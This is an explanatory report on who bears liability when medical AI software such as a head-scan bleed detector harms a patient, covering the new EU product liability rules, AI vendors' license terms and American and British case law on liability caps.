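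If a defective product and a third party both caused the harm, the third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Neither a contract nor national law can exclude or cap that liability, but the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from others afterwards.

A hospital can count as a manufacturer too. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so it could cover a hospital that builds its own bleed detector. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. If a hospital retrained the developer's model on its own scans without the developer's permission, it might take on the developer's liability.

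### Limits of the new rules

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breach of privacy. Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for a flight, would have no claim under it, and neither would an applicant like Derek Mobley. Only people can claim, so a hospital can't use it to recover its own losses. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects.

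Manufacturers still have several defenses. The most important is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time. This defense is weak when the developer's own tests showed the problem, as with the small bleeds, but stronger for an unexpected failure in a rare type of patient. For software, the period that counts lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates, so a developer can't rely only on what scientists knew on the day of sale.

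A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. The claimant must also sue within 10 years of the product's release, or within 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

The starting date may be the biggest limit on the new rules for the next few years. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, after a correction to the text, the rules apply to products marketed after December 8, 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products. If the hospital's software was on the European market in 2025, a patient injured by it in 2027 would generally fall under the old law, which doesn't mention software. A product that has been substantially modified counts as newly marketed. An update or continued learning can be a substantial modification, but a routine update isn't. Courts will have to decide which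 updates are substantial.

### Which countries have adopted it

EU directives take effect through national laws, which in this case are due by December 9, 2026. Many countries will miss that deadline. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) covers progress in central and eastern Europe as of late November, and a Reed Smith survey covers all 27 countries as of late summer. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the law covers apps and AI systems from December 9.

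| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Not adopted by late November; draft published | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by late summer | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
| No known public movement by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

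Some countries in the last three rows may have acted since. If a country is late, a patient generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private developer. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the patient might be able to sue the government for the delay. Bulgaria's draft would apply to products marketed from December 9 even if parliament adopts it later, according to Wolf Theiss.

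National laws will still differ, although the Directive mostly forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for difficult cases, and the EU Court of Justice may have to decide whether that is allowed. Compensation for pain and suffering will still depend on national law.

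### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims against deployers as well as developers. If a claimant proved, for example, that a hospital had ignored its duties in using an AI system, the court could have presumed that this fault led to the system's harmful output or its failure to produce the right one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

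In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Member states and the European Parliament had made little progress, and industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made it unnecessary. The Commission was also promising businesses simpler rules at the time, which probably made it less willing to keep trying. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

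The industry argument is reasonable for physical injuries caused by defective software, where a claimant now doesn't have to prove fault, but not for harms that the product rules leave out. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a job or a loan, or a hospital harms a patient by using good software badly, the person harmed has to rely on ordinary national law or on specific rules such as the GDPR's right to compensation.

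### The missed bleed under both systems

Suppose the patient's bleed was small, the developer advertised only the overall miss rate of 5 percent, the radiologist was also negligent, and the loss was $5 million. In one version, the hospital is in the United States. In the other, it is in Germany, and the software first reached the European market in January 2027.

| Question | United States | Germany, under the new rules |
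|---|---|---|
| Is the software a product? | Depends on the state and the judge | Yes |
| Can the patient get the developer's test results? | Usually, if the case survives a motion to dismiss | Yes, once the claim is plausible and if disclosure is proportionate |
| Must the patient prove a better design? | In most states, for a design claim | No, though it would be useful evidence |
| Would a warning to the radiologist protect the developer? | Usually, against a failure-to-warn claim | Not if the software was defective anyway |
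| Does FDA or similar approval block the claim? | Probably not, because the FDA only cleared the software | No |
| Does the radiologist's negligence reduce the developer's share? | In many states | Not as far as the patient is concerned |

In the United States, the patient's best claim is probably failure to warn, because the developer knew that its software missed a fifth of small bleeds and didn't say so. The developer would argue that the radiologist's carelessness was the real cause. That shouldn't defeat the claim entirely, since a developer can foresee that radiologists will sometimes miss what the software misses. But if the jury assigned 70 percent of the fault to the radiologist and 30 percent to the developer, in many states the developer would owe only its share, $1.5 million.

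In Germany, the developer could owe the patient the whole $5 million, whatever the radiologist did. The patient could use the test results as evidence of a defect, and might not have to explain why the software missed this scan. The patient would find it harder to persuade the court that the software was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, because nobody can expect software to find every bleed. If radiologists working alone also miss a fifth of small bleeds, the developer could argue that its software is as good as they are, but the patient has a much better case if they miss only a twentieth.

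The presumptions help a patient who can't find out how the software failed, but a court still has to decide what miss rate is acceptable, and the Directive doesn't specify one. American juries face almost the same question when they weigh a lower threshold against more false alarms. Developers and patients will find the answer hard to predict until courts in either system have decided some cases.

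A German developer that paid the patient could try to recover part of the $5 million from the hospital, as the radiologist's employer. The Directive leaves that dispute to national law, so the terms of the license could still affect which of the two finally bears the loss.

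## What software licenses say about errors and harm

The developer writes the license, and most of its clauses leave the hospital with losses that the developer might otherwise have to share.

Makers of radiology software rarely publish their contracts with hospitals, but companies that sell general-purpose AI models publish standard terms with much the same clauses. The main examples here are the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* add rules about medical use.

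| Clause | Example of the wording | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty disclaimer | "as is" (OpenAI) | The customer bears the risk that the output is wrong |
| Exclusion of indirect losses | "consequential, incidental, special, indirect, or exemplary damages" (Anthropic) | The customer bears knock-on losses, such as lost profits |
| Liability cap | "limited to Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" (Anthropic) | The customer bears any loss above the cap |
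| Developer's indemnity | "violates any third-party intellectual property right" (Anthropic) | The developer pays for copyright and patent claims against the customer, but not for patients' claims |
| Customer's indemnity | "use of the Services in violation of this Agreement" (OpenAI) | The customer pays for some claims that other people bring against the developer |
| Clinical-judgment clause | "exercise independent professional judgment" (OpenAI) | The clinician has to catch the software's errors |
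| Ban on medical use | "You may not use the Services in clinical practice" (Google) | A customer that ignores the ban bears the consequences |
| Arbitration | "final, binding arbitration" (Anthropic) | A private arbitrator decides disputes instead of a court |

### Warranties and excluded losses

Under US sales law, a seller often implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary use, and that they suit the buyer's particular purpose if the seller knew of that purpose and the buyer relied on the seller's skill. Where these implied warranties apply to software, a hospital could argue that a program sold for checking stroke patients shouldn't miss a fifth of small bleeds. A warranty disclaimer is meant to remove both promises.

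The MIT License, a short open-source license from the 1980s, offers software "without warranty of any kind" and excludes the developers' liability for any claim. The Apache License has similar terms, but lets a company that redistributes the software sell its own warranty. Such disclaimers are easy to defend when a programmer gives code away.

The business terms give a little more to a customer such as a hospital that pays $200,000 a year. OpenAI promises that its services will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. It doesn't promise that the output will be accurate, and it makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating it. Suppose the head-scan developer made the same promise and its manual gave a miss rate of 5 percent. The hospital probably wouldn't have a claim over a single missed bleed, because the manual says some will be missed, but it would have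 one if the software missed 20 percent of bleeds.

The exclusion of indirect, or consequential, losses could cost the hospital even more than the cap. *EHR Contracts Untangled* (2016) is a guide for buyers of electronic health record (EHR) software, written by private-sector lawyers for the US government's health IT office (ONC). It gives the cost of replacement software as an example of a direct loss, and lost profits and damage to reputation as examples of consequential losses. The developer might argue that the $5 million the hospital paid to the patient is also a consequential loss. If a court agreed, the hospital would recover none of that payment, however high the cap.

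### The cap in the missed-bleed example

Even if the hospital proves that the developer broke the license and persuades the court that its $5 million payment is a direct loss, the cap limits its recovery to $200,000.

The hospital could recover even less. OpenAI's cap is based on what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. Under that wording, a hospital that pays monthly and has used the software for only three months would have a cap of $50,000. ONC also warns that a cap often covers all claims together. If the same fault injured five patients and each lost $5 million, the hospital would recover $200,000 of $25 million, or 0.8 percent.

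A higher multiple of the fees doesn't help much, since three years' fees would still be only $600,000. The underlying problem, as ONC points out, is that the fee is unrelated to the harm the software can do. If a hospital negotiated a 20 percent discount, its protection would fall by the same percentage.

OpenAI and Anthropic cap the customer's liability as well as their own. These mutual caps favor the developer, because a wrong answer is more likely to cost a hospital millions than the hospital is to cost the developer that much. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct. Anthropic applies its cap to the customer's negligence and strict product liability claims, as far as the law allows, and the only exception it lists is for indemnities.

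Medical developers face the same terms when they build on another company's model. A start-up that pays OpenAI $20,000 a year for the model behind a medical assistant could ordinarily recover no more than $20,000 from OpenAI for a wrong answer, even if it owed more to the hospitals that bought the assistant.

### Indemnities in each direction

An indemnity clause that protects the developer can make the hospital pay for claims against the developer. According to ONC, many standard contracts for health record software required the hospital to cover patients' claims against the developer, even if the software had caused all of the harm. A clause that protects the hospital can make the developer pay for claims against the hospital.

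The table shows who ends up paying the patient's $5 million under different licenses, if the hospital can prove the developer broke the license and the exclusion of indirect losses doesn't apply. It leaves out legal costs and any contribution that one defendant could legally claim from the other without an indemnity.

| What the license provides | Patient collects from the hospital | Patient collects from the developer |
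|---|---|---|
| $200,000 cap, no indemnity for patients' claims | Hospital $4.8 million, developer $0.2 million | Developer $5 million |
| $200,000 cap, and the hospital indemnifies the developer without a limit | Hospital $4.8 million, developer $0.2 million | Hospital $5 million |
| The developer indemnifies the hospital, but only up to the $200,000 cap | Hospital $4.8 million, developer $0.2 million | Developer $5 million |
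| The developer indemnifies the hospital without a limit | Developer $5 million | Developer $5 million |
| Each indemnifies the other for its own share of the fault, here 70 percent hospital and 30 percent developer | Hospital $3.5 million, developer $1.5 million | Hospital $3.5 million, developer $1.5 million |

A developer's indemnity is worth little to a hospital if the license's liability cap also applies to the indemnity, so the hospital's lawyers have to read the two clauses together.

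The second row is the worst for the hospital, which pays $5 million even when the patient sues only the developer. Its insurer may also refuse to cover this because, according to ONC, most professional and general liability policies exclude liability that the policyholder has only because of a contract.

OpenAI and Anthropic exempt indemnities from their liability caps, but the companies and their customers indemnify each other against different claims. The companies promise to defend business customers against intellectual property claims, which doesn't help a hospital with an injured patient. The customer's indemnity can be broader. OpenAI's business customers must indemnify it against claims related to the applications they build and to their content, which includes the model's output. If a hospital built a symptom checker on OpenAI's model and a patient sued OpenAI over the checker's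 advice, the hospital could owe OpenAI the full amount. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the customer's inputs or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

### Clinical-judgment clauses

The Anthropic policy requires human review for diagnosis, treatment and other high-risk uses. It took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. A qualified person with authority to change a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone relies on it, and "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. Decisions entirely in someone's favor, such as approving care that a clinician ordered, don't need this review.

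The rule resembles the oversight that some laws require, but a breach can also make one company owe the other money. If a hospital let its staff approve recommendations in batches and a patient sued Anthropic over one of them, the hospital might have to indemnify Anthropic without any cap.

The hospital usually agrees to the license, and the clinician may never see it. If a radiologist is careless, malpractice law, rather than the contract between the hospital and the developer, makes the radiologist owe the patient compensation. The clause can still help the developer in court, as it did in *Sampson v. HeartWise*.

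### Medical products and bans on medical use

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026 to help hospitals give patients more consistent, higher-quality care, but its terms require users to always verify the information and prohibit them from relying "primarily or solely" on the output when making decisions about a patient (OpenAI). The terms also prohibit using it to analyze medical images, heart tracings or genomic sequences, so a hospital that used it to read head scans would break the agreement.

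These limits closely follow the conditions under which Congress exempted decision-support software from device regulation. OpenAI probably chose them at least partly to keep the product exempt. They are useful safety advice, but they also help the company defend itself if a clinician relies too much on the output.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI states that none of its services is meant to diagnose or treat a health condition. That is hard to reconcile with a product meant to inform decisions about patients, since most of those decisions concern diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI could reply that the software only supplies information and the clinician makes the diagnosis. But a hospital buys the product because it expects that information to improve the diagnosis, and the contract may not promise that it will. ONC warns buyers that they can't rely on marketing materials or a demonstration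 unless the contract includes the same promises.

Google's terms for a service that lets developers build on its Gemini models prohibit using the models in clinical practice or to give medical advice. The ban dates from March 2024 at the latest (Google). Such a ban can keep a general-purpose model away from work nobody tested it for. It does less good if the company knows that customers ignore it and keeps selling to them, because it then mainly gives the company a defense.

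### Individual users and arbitration

A person who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms is both the customer and the person who may be harmed, so unlike the patient in the missed-bleed example, they have agreed to the liability cap themselves.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap its liability to an individual at $100 or twelve months' payments, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the cap at the greater of $100 or six months' payments. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user could recover up to $100 from either. Anthropic also asks individual users to indemnify it against losses arising from their use, while OpenAI asks this only of businesses and organizations.

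OpenAI's terms forbid individual users from basing medical decisions about a person on output about that person. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about their health. Read literally, the terms could forbid someone from skipping a doctor's appointment because of an answer from ChatGPT Health.

OpenAI's individual users also agree to arbitrate most disputes, although they can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Anthropic's business customers must arbitrate in San Francisco, or in Dublin if they are in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Arbitration can be faster than a lawsuit, but arbitrators' decisions usually stay private, so if a hospital proved a serious fault in the software, other hospitals that use it might not find out. The hospital's patients didn't agree to arbitrate and can generally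 still sue in court.

### "Hold harmless" clauses in health record software

Hospitals were arguing about these terms long before they bought AI. In the best-known criticism, *Health care information technology vendors' "hold harmless" clause* (2009), the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda objected to contracts that left clinicians and hospitals responsible for faults in the software. Holding a company harmless means agreeing not to make it pay for a loss, and often also agreeing to cover other people's claims against it.

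The developers relied on the learned intermediary rule, arguing that they can't practice medicine and that clinicians should therefore be accountable for spotting errors. Penn Medicine lists some of the errors that Koppel and Kreda had in mind:

- Software miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls, and a trauma team happened to notice.
- Software confused kilograms with pounds when using a patient's weight to work out a dose.
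- Software removed warnings about potentially fatal drug allergies.

Koppel and Kreda's objection is strongest for errors that a doctor has no way to notice, such as a missing allergy warning, and weaker for errors that a careful doctor might catch, such as an absurd dose. They accepted that developers shouldn't be held responsible for misuse or for medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance.

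Critics also objected to clauses that stopped hospitals from telling one another about software faults. These clauses make clinicians' jobs harder, because a hospital that finds a fault can't warn others to look for it. A 2020 federal rule barred developers of certified health record software from restricting most communication about safety problems.

In a position paper reported by CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011), the American Medical Informatics Association, which represents specialists in health information, called hold harmless clauses unethical. According to a reply on The Health Care Blog, the concern was exaggerated because the developer's first draft is an "opening bid" that the buyer can negotiate. This is true for a large hospital chain with its own lawyers, but a small practice may have little choice.

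According to the law firm King & Spalding, 2013 guidance for buyers from the US government's health IT office (ONC) noted that many developers' contracts made customers responsible for all injuries the software caused, even those caused by a bug. *EHR Contracts Untangled* (Anthony and Mahler, 2016), which updated that guidance, advises buyers to resist these indemnity clauses and to assign each risk to the party with the most control over it. Buyers can also leave the indemnity out, in which case ONC expects that most courts would divide the loss according to who caused it.

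### Developers' reasons

Developers most often justify liability limits by telling buyers that the software would cost much more without them. They may be right, judging by the hospital with 10,000 head scans, where the software and the radiologist together missed three bleeds. At an average loss of $100,000 per missed bleed, the yearly loss is $300,000, more than the $200,000 license fee. A developer that had to cover all of it would need to charge about $500,000.

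But the hospital would no longer bear the $300,000, so on average it would be no worse off. The developer would also have a stronger reason to improve the software, since preventing one of the three misses at each of 300 hospitals would save it $30 million a year. ONC suggests asking the developer what the price would be without the cap. The buyer would at least learn how much the developer thinks the risk is worth.

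In these figures, the developer pays for every missed bleed, which is more than the law requires. Some bleeds are too faint for any competent radiologist or reasonable program to find. Even so, a small developer might not survive a single $5 million claim. Companies also use liability limits to decide what they can offer, and Anthropic tells individual users that it would not offer its services on these terms without such limits.

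Companies that sell general-purpose models have a better reason to limit their liability, because they can't foresee every use. The same model can write advertisements or suggest a drug dose, and the company may charge the same for both, so it can't easily predict the losses or set a price that covers them. This reason hardly applies to the head-scan software, which has one purpose that the developer chose and tested.

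Developers also point out that they don't control the clinic. The hospital decides who reads the scans and how quickly, and the radiologist knows things about the patient that the software doesn't. Some add that it is too hard to tell which of many factors harmed a patient. ONC replies that the clinician should be responsible for diagnosis and treatment, and the developer for whether the software records and transfers data accurately.

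That division worked fairly well for health records but is harder to apply to software that proposes a diagnosis, because the software's output is part of the diagnostic work. In the missed-bleed example, the developer sets the threshold and chooses which test results to disclose, while the hospital controls the radiologist's workload. The developer's lack of control over the workload is a good reason not to hold it liable for harm the workload causes, but it doesn't explain why the hospital should be liable for harm caused by the threshold.

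### What buyers negotiate instead

Lawyers who advise hospitals now recommend more balanced terms. Their articles show what buyers ask for and sometimes get, but not how often developers agree to those terms.

Customers can request a warranty of accuracy. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* gives a sample clause from a recent contract that leaves clinical decisions with the customer but adds that the "Vendor remains liable for outputs that fail to meet warranted accuracy standards". The contract lists the standards in an exhibit, and the developer needs the customer's consent to change them or to replace the underlying language models. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) also recommends that the developer promise to reduce known biases, retrain the software when necessary and disclose its limitations.

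If the developer warrants that the software misses no more than 5 percent of all bleeds, it could miss 20 percent of the small ones and still comply, so the hospital should ask for a separate figure for small bleeds. The hospital also needs enough cases to prove a breach. A program with a true miss rate of 5 percent has about a 6 percent chance of missing at least 9 of 100 bleeds, so the developer could blame one bad year on luck. The sample clause partly avoids this problem by also making the developer liable for material errors "directly attributable" to its platform, which could include a single missed bleed.

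Buyers also try to divide liability by cause. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, suggests separate provisions for flaws in the model, wrong or biased outputs, faulty integration, poor data from the hospital, and misuse. In the missed-bleed example, the developer might accept losses from an undisclosed weakness in detecting small bleeds, and the hospital might accept losses from giving radiologists too little time. Both causes could contribute to the same injury, so the license should also set out how to split the loss.

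Buyers can ask for an exception to the cap for injuries to patients, or for a separate, higher limit, which lawyers call a "supercap" (ArentFox Schiff). If the license kept the $200,000 cap for ordinary disputes but set a $3 million supercap for patient harm, the hospital would recover $3 million of its $5 million payment. The hospital would also want the license to classify compensation paid to patients as a direct loss. Otherwise the developer could argue that the license excludes the payment as an indirect loss and that the hospital should recover nothing.

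Morgan Lewis advises that clinicians keep the final decision, which is sensible for patients but may weaken the hospital's legal position. A developer could later cite contract wording to that effect, like its own clinical-judgment clause, to argue that it owes nothing. The sample clause with the accuracy warranty addresses this by keeping the developer liable even though the customer makes the clinical decisions.

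None of these promises helps if the developer can't pay. A start-up with $1 million in the bank can sign an unlimited indemnity and go bankrupt after the first claim. Hospitals' lawyers therefore recommend requiring developers to carry insurance, including cover for errors in their technology. ArentFox Schiff advises checking every year that the insurance is still adequate.

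## Whether the license terms hold up in court

A hospital that signed a license with a $200,000 liability cap might still recover more, because courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms. American courts usually enforce disclaimers and caps between businesses but are more skeptical when the customer is an individual. A license generally doesn't bind a patient who never agreed to it, although it can still affect the patient's claim. British law restricts these terms much more than American law does.

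### American rules for business contracts

The main American rules come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted, with some variations. Section 2-316 covers warranty disclaimers, and section 2-719 covers caps and other limits on what a buyer can recover.

A seller must mention "merchantability" to disclaim the implied promise that goods are fit for ordinary use, and a written disclaimer must be conspicuous (Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-316*). Under California's version of the rule, a seller can disclaim fitness for the buyer's particular purpose only in conspicuous writing (Public.Law's *Commercial Code section 2316*). Because disclaimers must be conspicuous, many licenses print them in capital letters. A seller can usually disclaim both promises with the phrase "as is" too. A competent lawyer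 can meet these requirements in a few lines, so they mainly protect buyers from badly drafted licenses.

An express promise is harder for a seller to take back. If a contract contains both a promise and a disclaimer, a court reads them as consistent where it reasonably can, and otherwise disregards the disclaimer. If the head-scan license incorporated the manual's miss rate of 5 percent, for example, the words "as is" would not cancel that promise.

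Even if the hospital defeats the disclaimer, the cap may still limit what it can recover. Section 2-719, which Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy* (1965) reproduces with the official comments, lets the parties limit the buyer's remedy to a refund or a repair. One exception applies when a limited remedy fails "of its essential purpose". If the license entitled the hospital only to repairs and the developer couldn't repair the fault, the hospital could claim ordinary damages. Courts disagree about whether a separate exclusion of indirect losses would still apply. The exception doesn't help much against a cap, because the developer can always provide the promised remedy by paying the $200,000.

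The other exception is for terms that are unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court won't enforce them. Under the Code, a term that limits damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but one that limits commercial losses is not. This presumption probably doesn't help the hospital in the missed-bleed example. A person was injured, but hospital software isn't a consumer good, and the hospital is trying to recover money it paid out.

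It is also unclear how much software Article 2 covers, since it applies to goods. Courts have often applied it to software that a customer installs, but they are less likely to apply it to software that runs on the developer's own computers, which looks more like a service. If Article 2 does not apply, general contract law would, and it also allows liability caps between businesses unless the caps are unconscionable.

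### *Mortenson v. Timberline*

The best-known American decision on liability caps in software licenses involves M.A. Mortenson, a construction company. In July 1993 it ordered eight copies of a bidding program from a dealer for Timberline Software. That December it used the program to bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program displayed the same error message 19 times that day, but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won. It then discovered the bid was about $1.95 million too low.

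*MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000) concerned a software license that limited Timberline's liability to the license fee. Mortenson argued that its signed purchase order was the whole contract and that nobody at the company had seen the license. A majority of the Supreme Court of Washington held that Mortenson had accepted the license by using the software. The terms were on the disk pouches and inside the manuals, and the opening screen referred to them, so they applied whether or not Mortenson had read them.

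The court then considered whether the cap was unconscionable, which in Washington can be substantive or procedural. Substantive unconscionability concerns how harsh the term is, and judges have used phrases such as "shocking to the conscience" for it. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties made the contract, for example whether the seller hid the term in fine print. The court found neither, because Mortenson was a nationwide contractor that had bought Timberline's software before, the terms were in capitals, and the court considered such caps a normal way to divide unknown risks, especially for "an innovative product such as software".

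That reasoning has a weakness, because the risk was not entirely unknown. An internal Timberline memo that emerged during the lawsuit, dated May 26, nearly seven weeks before Mortenson's order, described a bug in the program and concluded that it did not appear to be a major problem. Timberline had sent a newer version to some of the customers who encountered the bug. The court nevertheless relied on the principle that a defect discovered after the sale doesn't make a cap unconscionable. That principle makes less sense when the seller knew of the defect than when neither side did.

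Justice Richard Sanders dissented on a different ground, that the parties had made their contract when the dealer signed the purchase order, so the license that arrived later was only a proposal to change it. He would have sent the case back to determine whether Mortenson had agreed to the change. This argument wouldn't help a hospital that signed the license before installing the software.

*Mortenson* suggests that an American court would probably enforce the $200,000 cap in the missed-bleed example. The hospital's best chance of avoiding the cap might be to allege that the developer deliberately concealed the miss rate for small bleeds. In many states, a company can't use a contract to shield itself from liability for its own fraud. California's highest court went further in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), holding that a contract can't limit damages for willful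 injury, even between two businesses. But the hospital would have to prove more than carelessness, and advertising an accurate overall miss rate may not amount to fraud.

### Britain's reasonableness test

Under Britain's *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses from negligence, the term or notice must be reasonable. The same test applies to breach of contract when the customer dealt on the business's written standard terms.

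The company has to prove that its term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the term caps liability, the court must consider what resources the company could expect to have for paying claims and whether it could have bought insurance. An American court following *Mortenson* instead presumes that a cap between businesses is valid unless the customer shows otherwise.

The absolute rule about death and injury protects the patient more clearly than the hospital. In *Thompson v. T. Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that the rule didn't prevent two businesses from agreeing which of them would finally pay for a fatal accident, because the victim's widow could still recover damages. If an English hospital paid a patient and then sued the developer, the developer could therefore argue that its liability cap only had to be reasonable.

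In *St Albans v. ICL*, a cap failed that test. In 1988 the city council of St Albans ordered software from International Computers Limited (ICL) to administer the community charge, a tax on each adult. The software reported a relevant population of about 97,385 instead of 94,419. As a result, the council set the charge too low and had to pay more to the county council. It claimed about £1.3 million from ICL, whose standard terms capped its liability at £100,000 or the price of the item, whichever was less.

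In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), ICL argued that the software was still in development and that the council had implicitly agreed to accept it "bugs and all". The Court of Appeal of England and Wales rejected this argument, reasoning that a buyer who knows a product is unfinished hasn't thereby agreed to accept one that doesn't work. ICL's argument resembles the attitude to bugs that Nissenbaum complained about in the same year.

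The £100,000 cap on ICL's liability also failed. According to a summary of the trial decision, *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, ICL had not tried to justify that figure, for example by the cost of insurance. ICL had £50 million of cover worldwide. The appeal judges agreed that the cap was unreasonable but reduced the damages by £484,000, because the council had collected that sum from the same taxpayers a year later. The remaining £685,000, to which the court added interest, was almost seven times the cap.

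British courts have since become more willing to enforce caps. Osborne Clarke's *Relief at liability can be limited verdict* describes *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), in which Watford claimed £5.5 million over faulty business software that had cost just over £100,000. The Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the contract price. SCL's *The Rebirth of Limited Liability Clauses?* describes the decision as a move away from the strictness of the ICL cases. It says one reason for the ruling was that Watford's own sales terms similarly excluded indirect losses.

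| Case | Loss claimed | Cap | Did the cap hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *St Albans* (England, 1996) | about £1.3 million | up to £100,000 | No |
| *Mortenson* (Washington, 2000) | about $1.95 million | the license fee | Yes |
| *Watford* (England, 2001) | £5.5 million | just over £100,000 | Yes |

How the parties arrived at the cap seems to matter more than its size relative to the loss, which doesn't explain these results, since Watford's cap covered a smaller share of the loss than the council's did. An English hospital that had its own lawyers and negotiated a lower price in return for the cap would probably be bound by it. One that took the developer's standard terms would have a better argument against the cap, especially if the developer had $10 million of insurance and couldn't explain why it had chosen $200,000.

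### Patients who never signed the license

The cap doesn't bind the patient because a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. Two companies can't take away a third person's right to sue for negligence. The EU's new product liability law also expressly prohibits this.

A patient who sues for breach of warranty, relying on the developer's promise to the hospital, usually has to accept the limits on that promise. But a court may refuse to enforce a limit on damages for injury, as Hawaii's highest court did in *Larsen v. Pacesetter Systems* (1992), a case about a pacemaker. According to the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the manufacturer failed to rebut the presumption that such a limit is unconscionable.

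A patient can still use the license as evidence of what the developer agreed to do. If a hotel hires a company to keep a vending machine safe and the machine electrocutes a guest, the guest's family can use the contract to help show that the company was responsible for the machine's safety. Similarly, if a developer agrees in a license to monitor its software's accuracy, a patient can use the license to help show that the developer was responsible for doing so. But a developer can also use the license to show that someone else was responsible for a task, such as making the diagnosis.

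British courts look carefully at terms that try to remove a duty this way. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1990), a surveyor valuing a house for a mortgage lender missed that a chimney was unsupported. The buyer relied on the report, and the chimney later collapsed. The buyer's documents stated that the surveyor accepted no responsibility to the buyer. The House of Lords held that this disclaimer had to be reasonable, because the surveyor would have owed the buyer a duty of care without it, and found that it was unreasonable.

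The developer of diagnostic software is in a similar position to the surveyor, since the hospital orders the report but the patient suffers if it is wrong. If a British court decided that a clinical-judgment clause was an attempt to avoid a duty to the patient, it couldn't enforce the clause against a claim for negligent injury, however reasonable the clause was. The developer would reply that the clause only describes how the work was divided.

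### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

*Sampson v. HeartWise* is the leading American case on this use of a license, but accounts of it often leave out much of what the court decided in its full opinion (Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*). For example, Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

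Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, that used a screening program HeartWise had developed. The clinic, owned by two family doctors, offered up to 31 tests.

The clinic's staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. HeartWise's staff entered them into its software, which compared them with preset criteria and produced a report marking each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

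Sampson, who was 29, had the tests in August 2015. One of the doctors read the electrocardiogram as normal. The clinic sent HeartWise the measurements from an ultrasound of the left side of the heart, but apparently not the images, and the report marked the result normal. The same doctor later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died.

On September 18 a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to Sampson's mother, gave him "a clean bill of health". He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

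His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors. She alleged negligence by all of them, and fraud by HeartWise and the clinic. The trial court ruled for every defendant without a trial. In May 2023 the Supreme Court of Alabama upheld parts of that ruling and reversed others:

| Claim | HeartWise | The clinic | The doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Dismissal upheld | Revived | Revived |
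| Fraud | Revived | Dismissal upheld | Not claimed |

The license was one of several reasons HeartWise won on negligence. It gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and HeartWise's tasks were to supply the software, enter the measurements and return the report. The court concluded that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and referring them to specialists.

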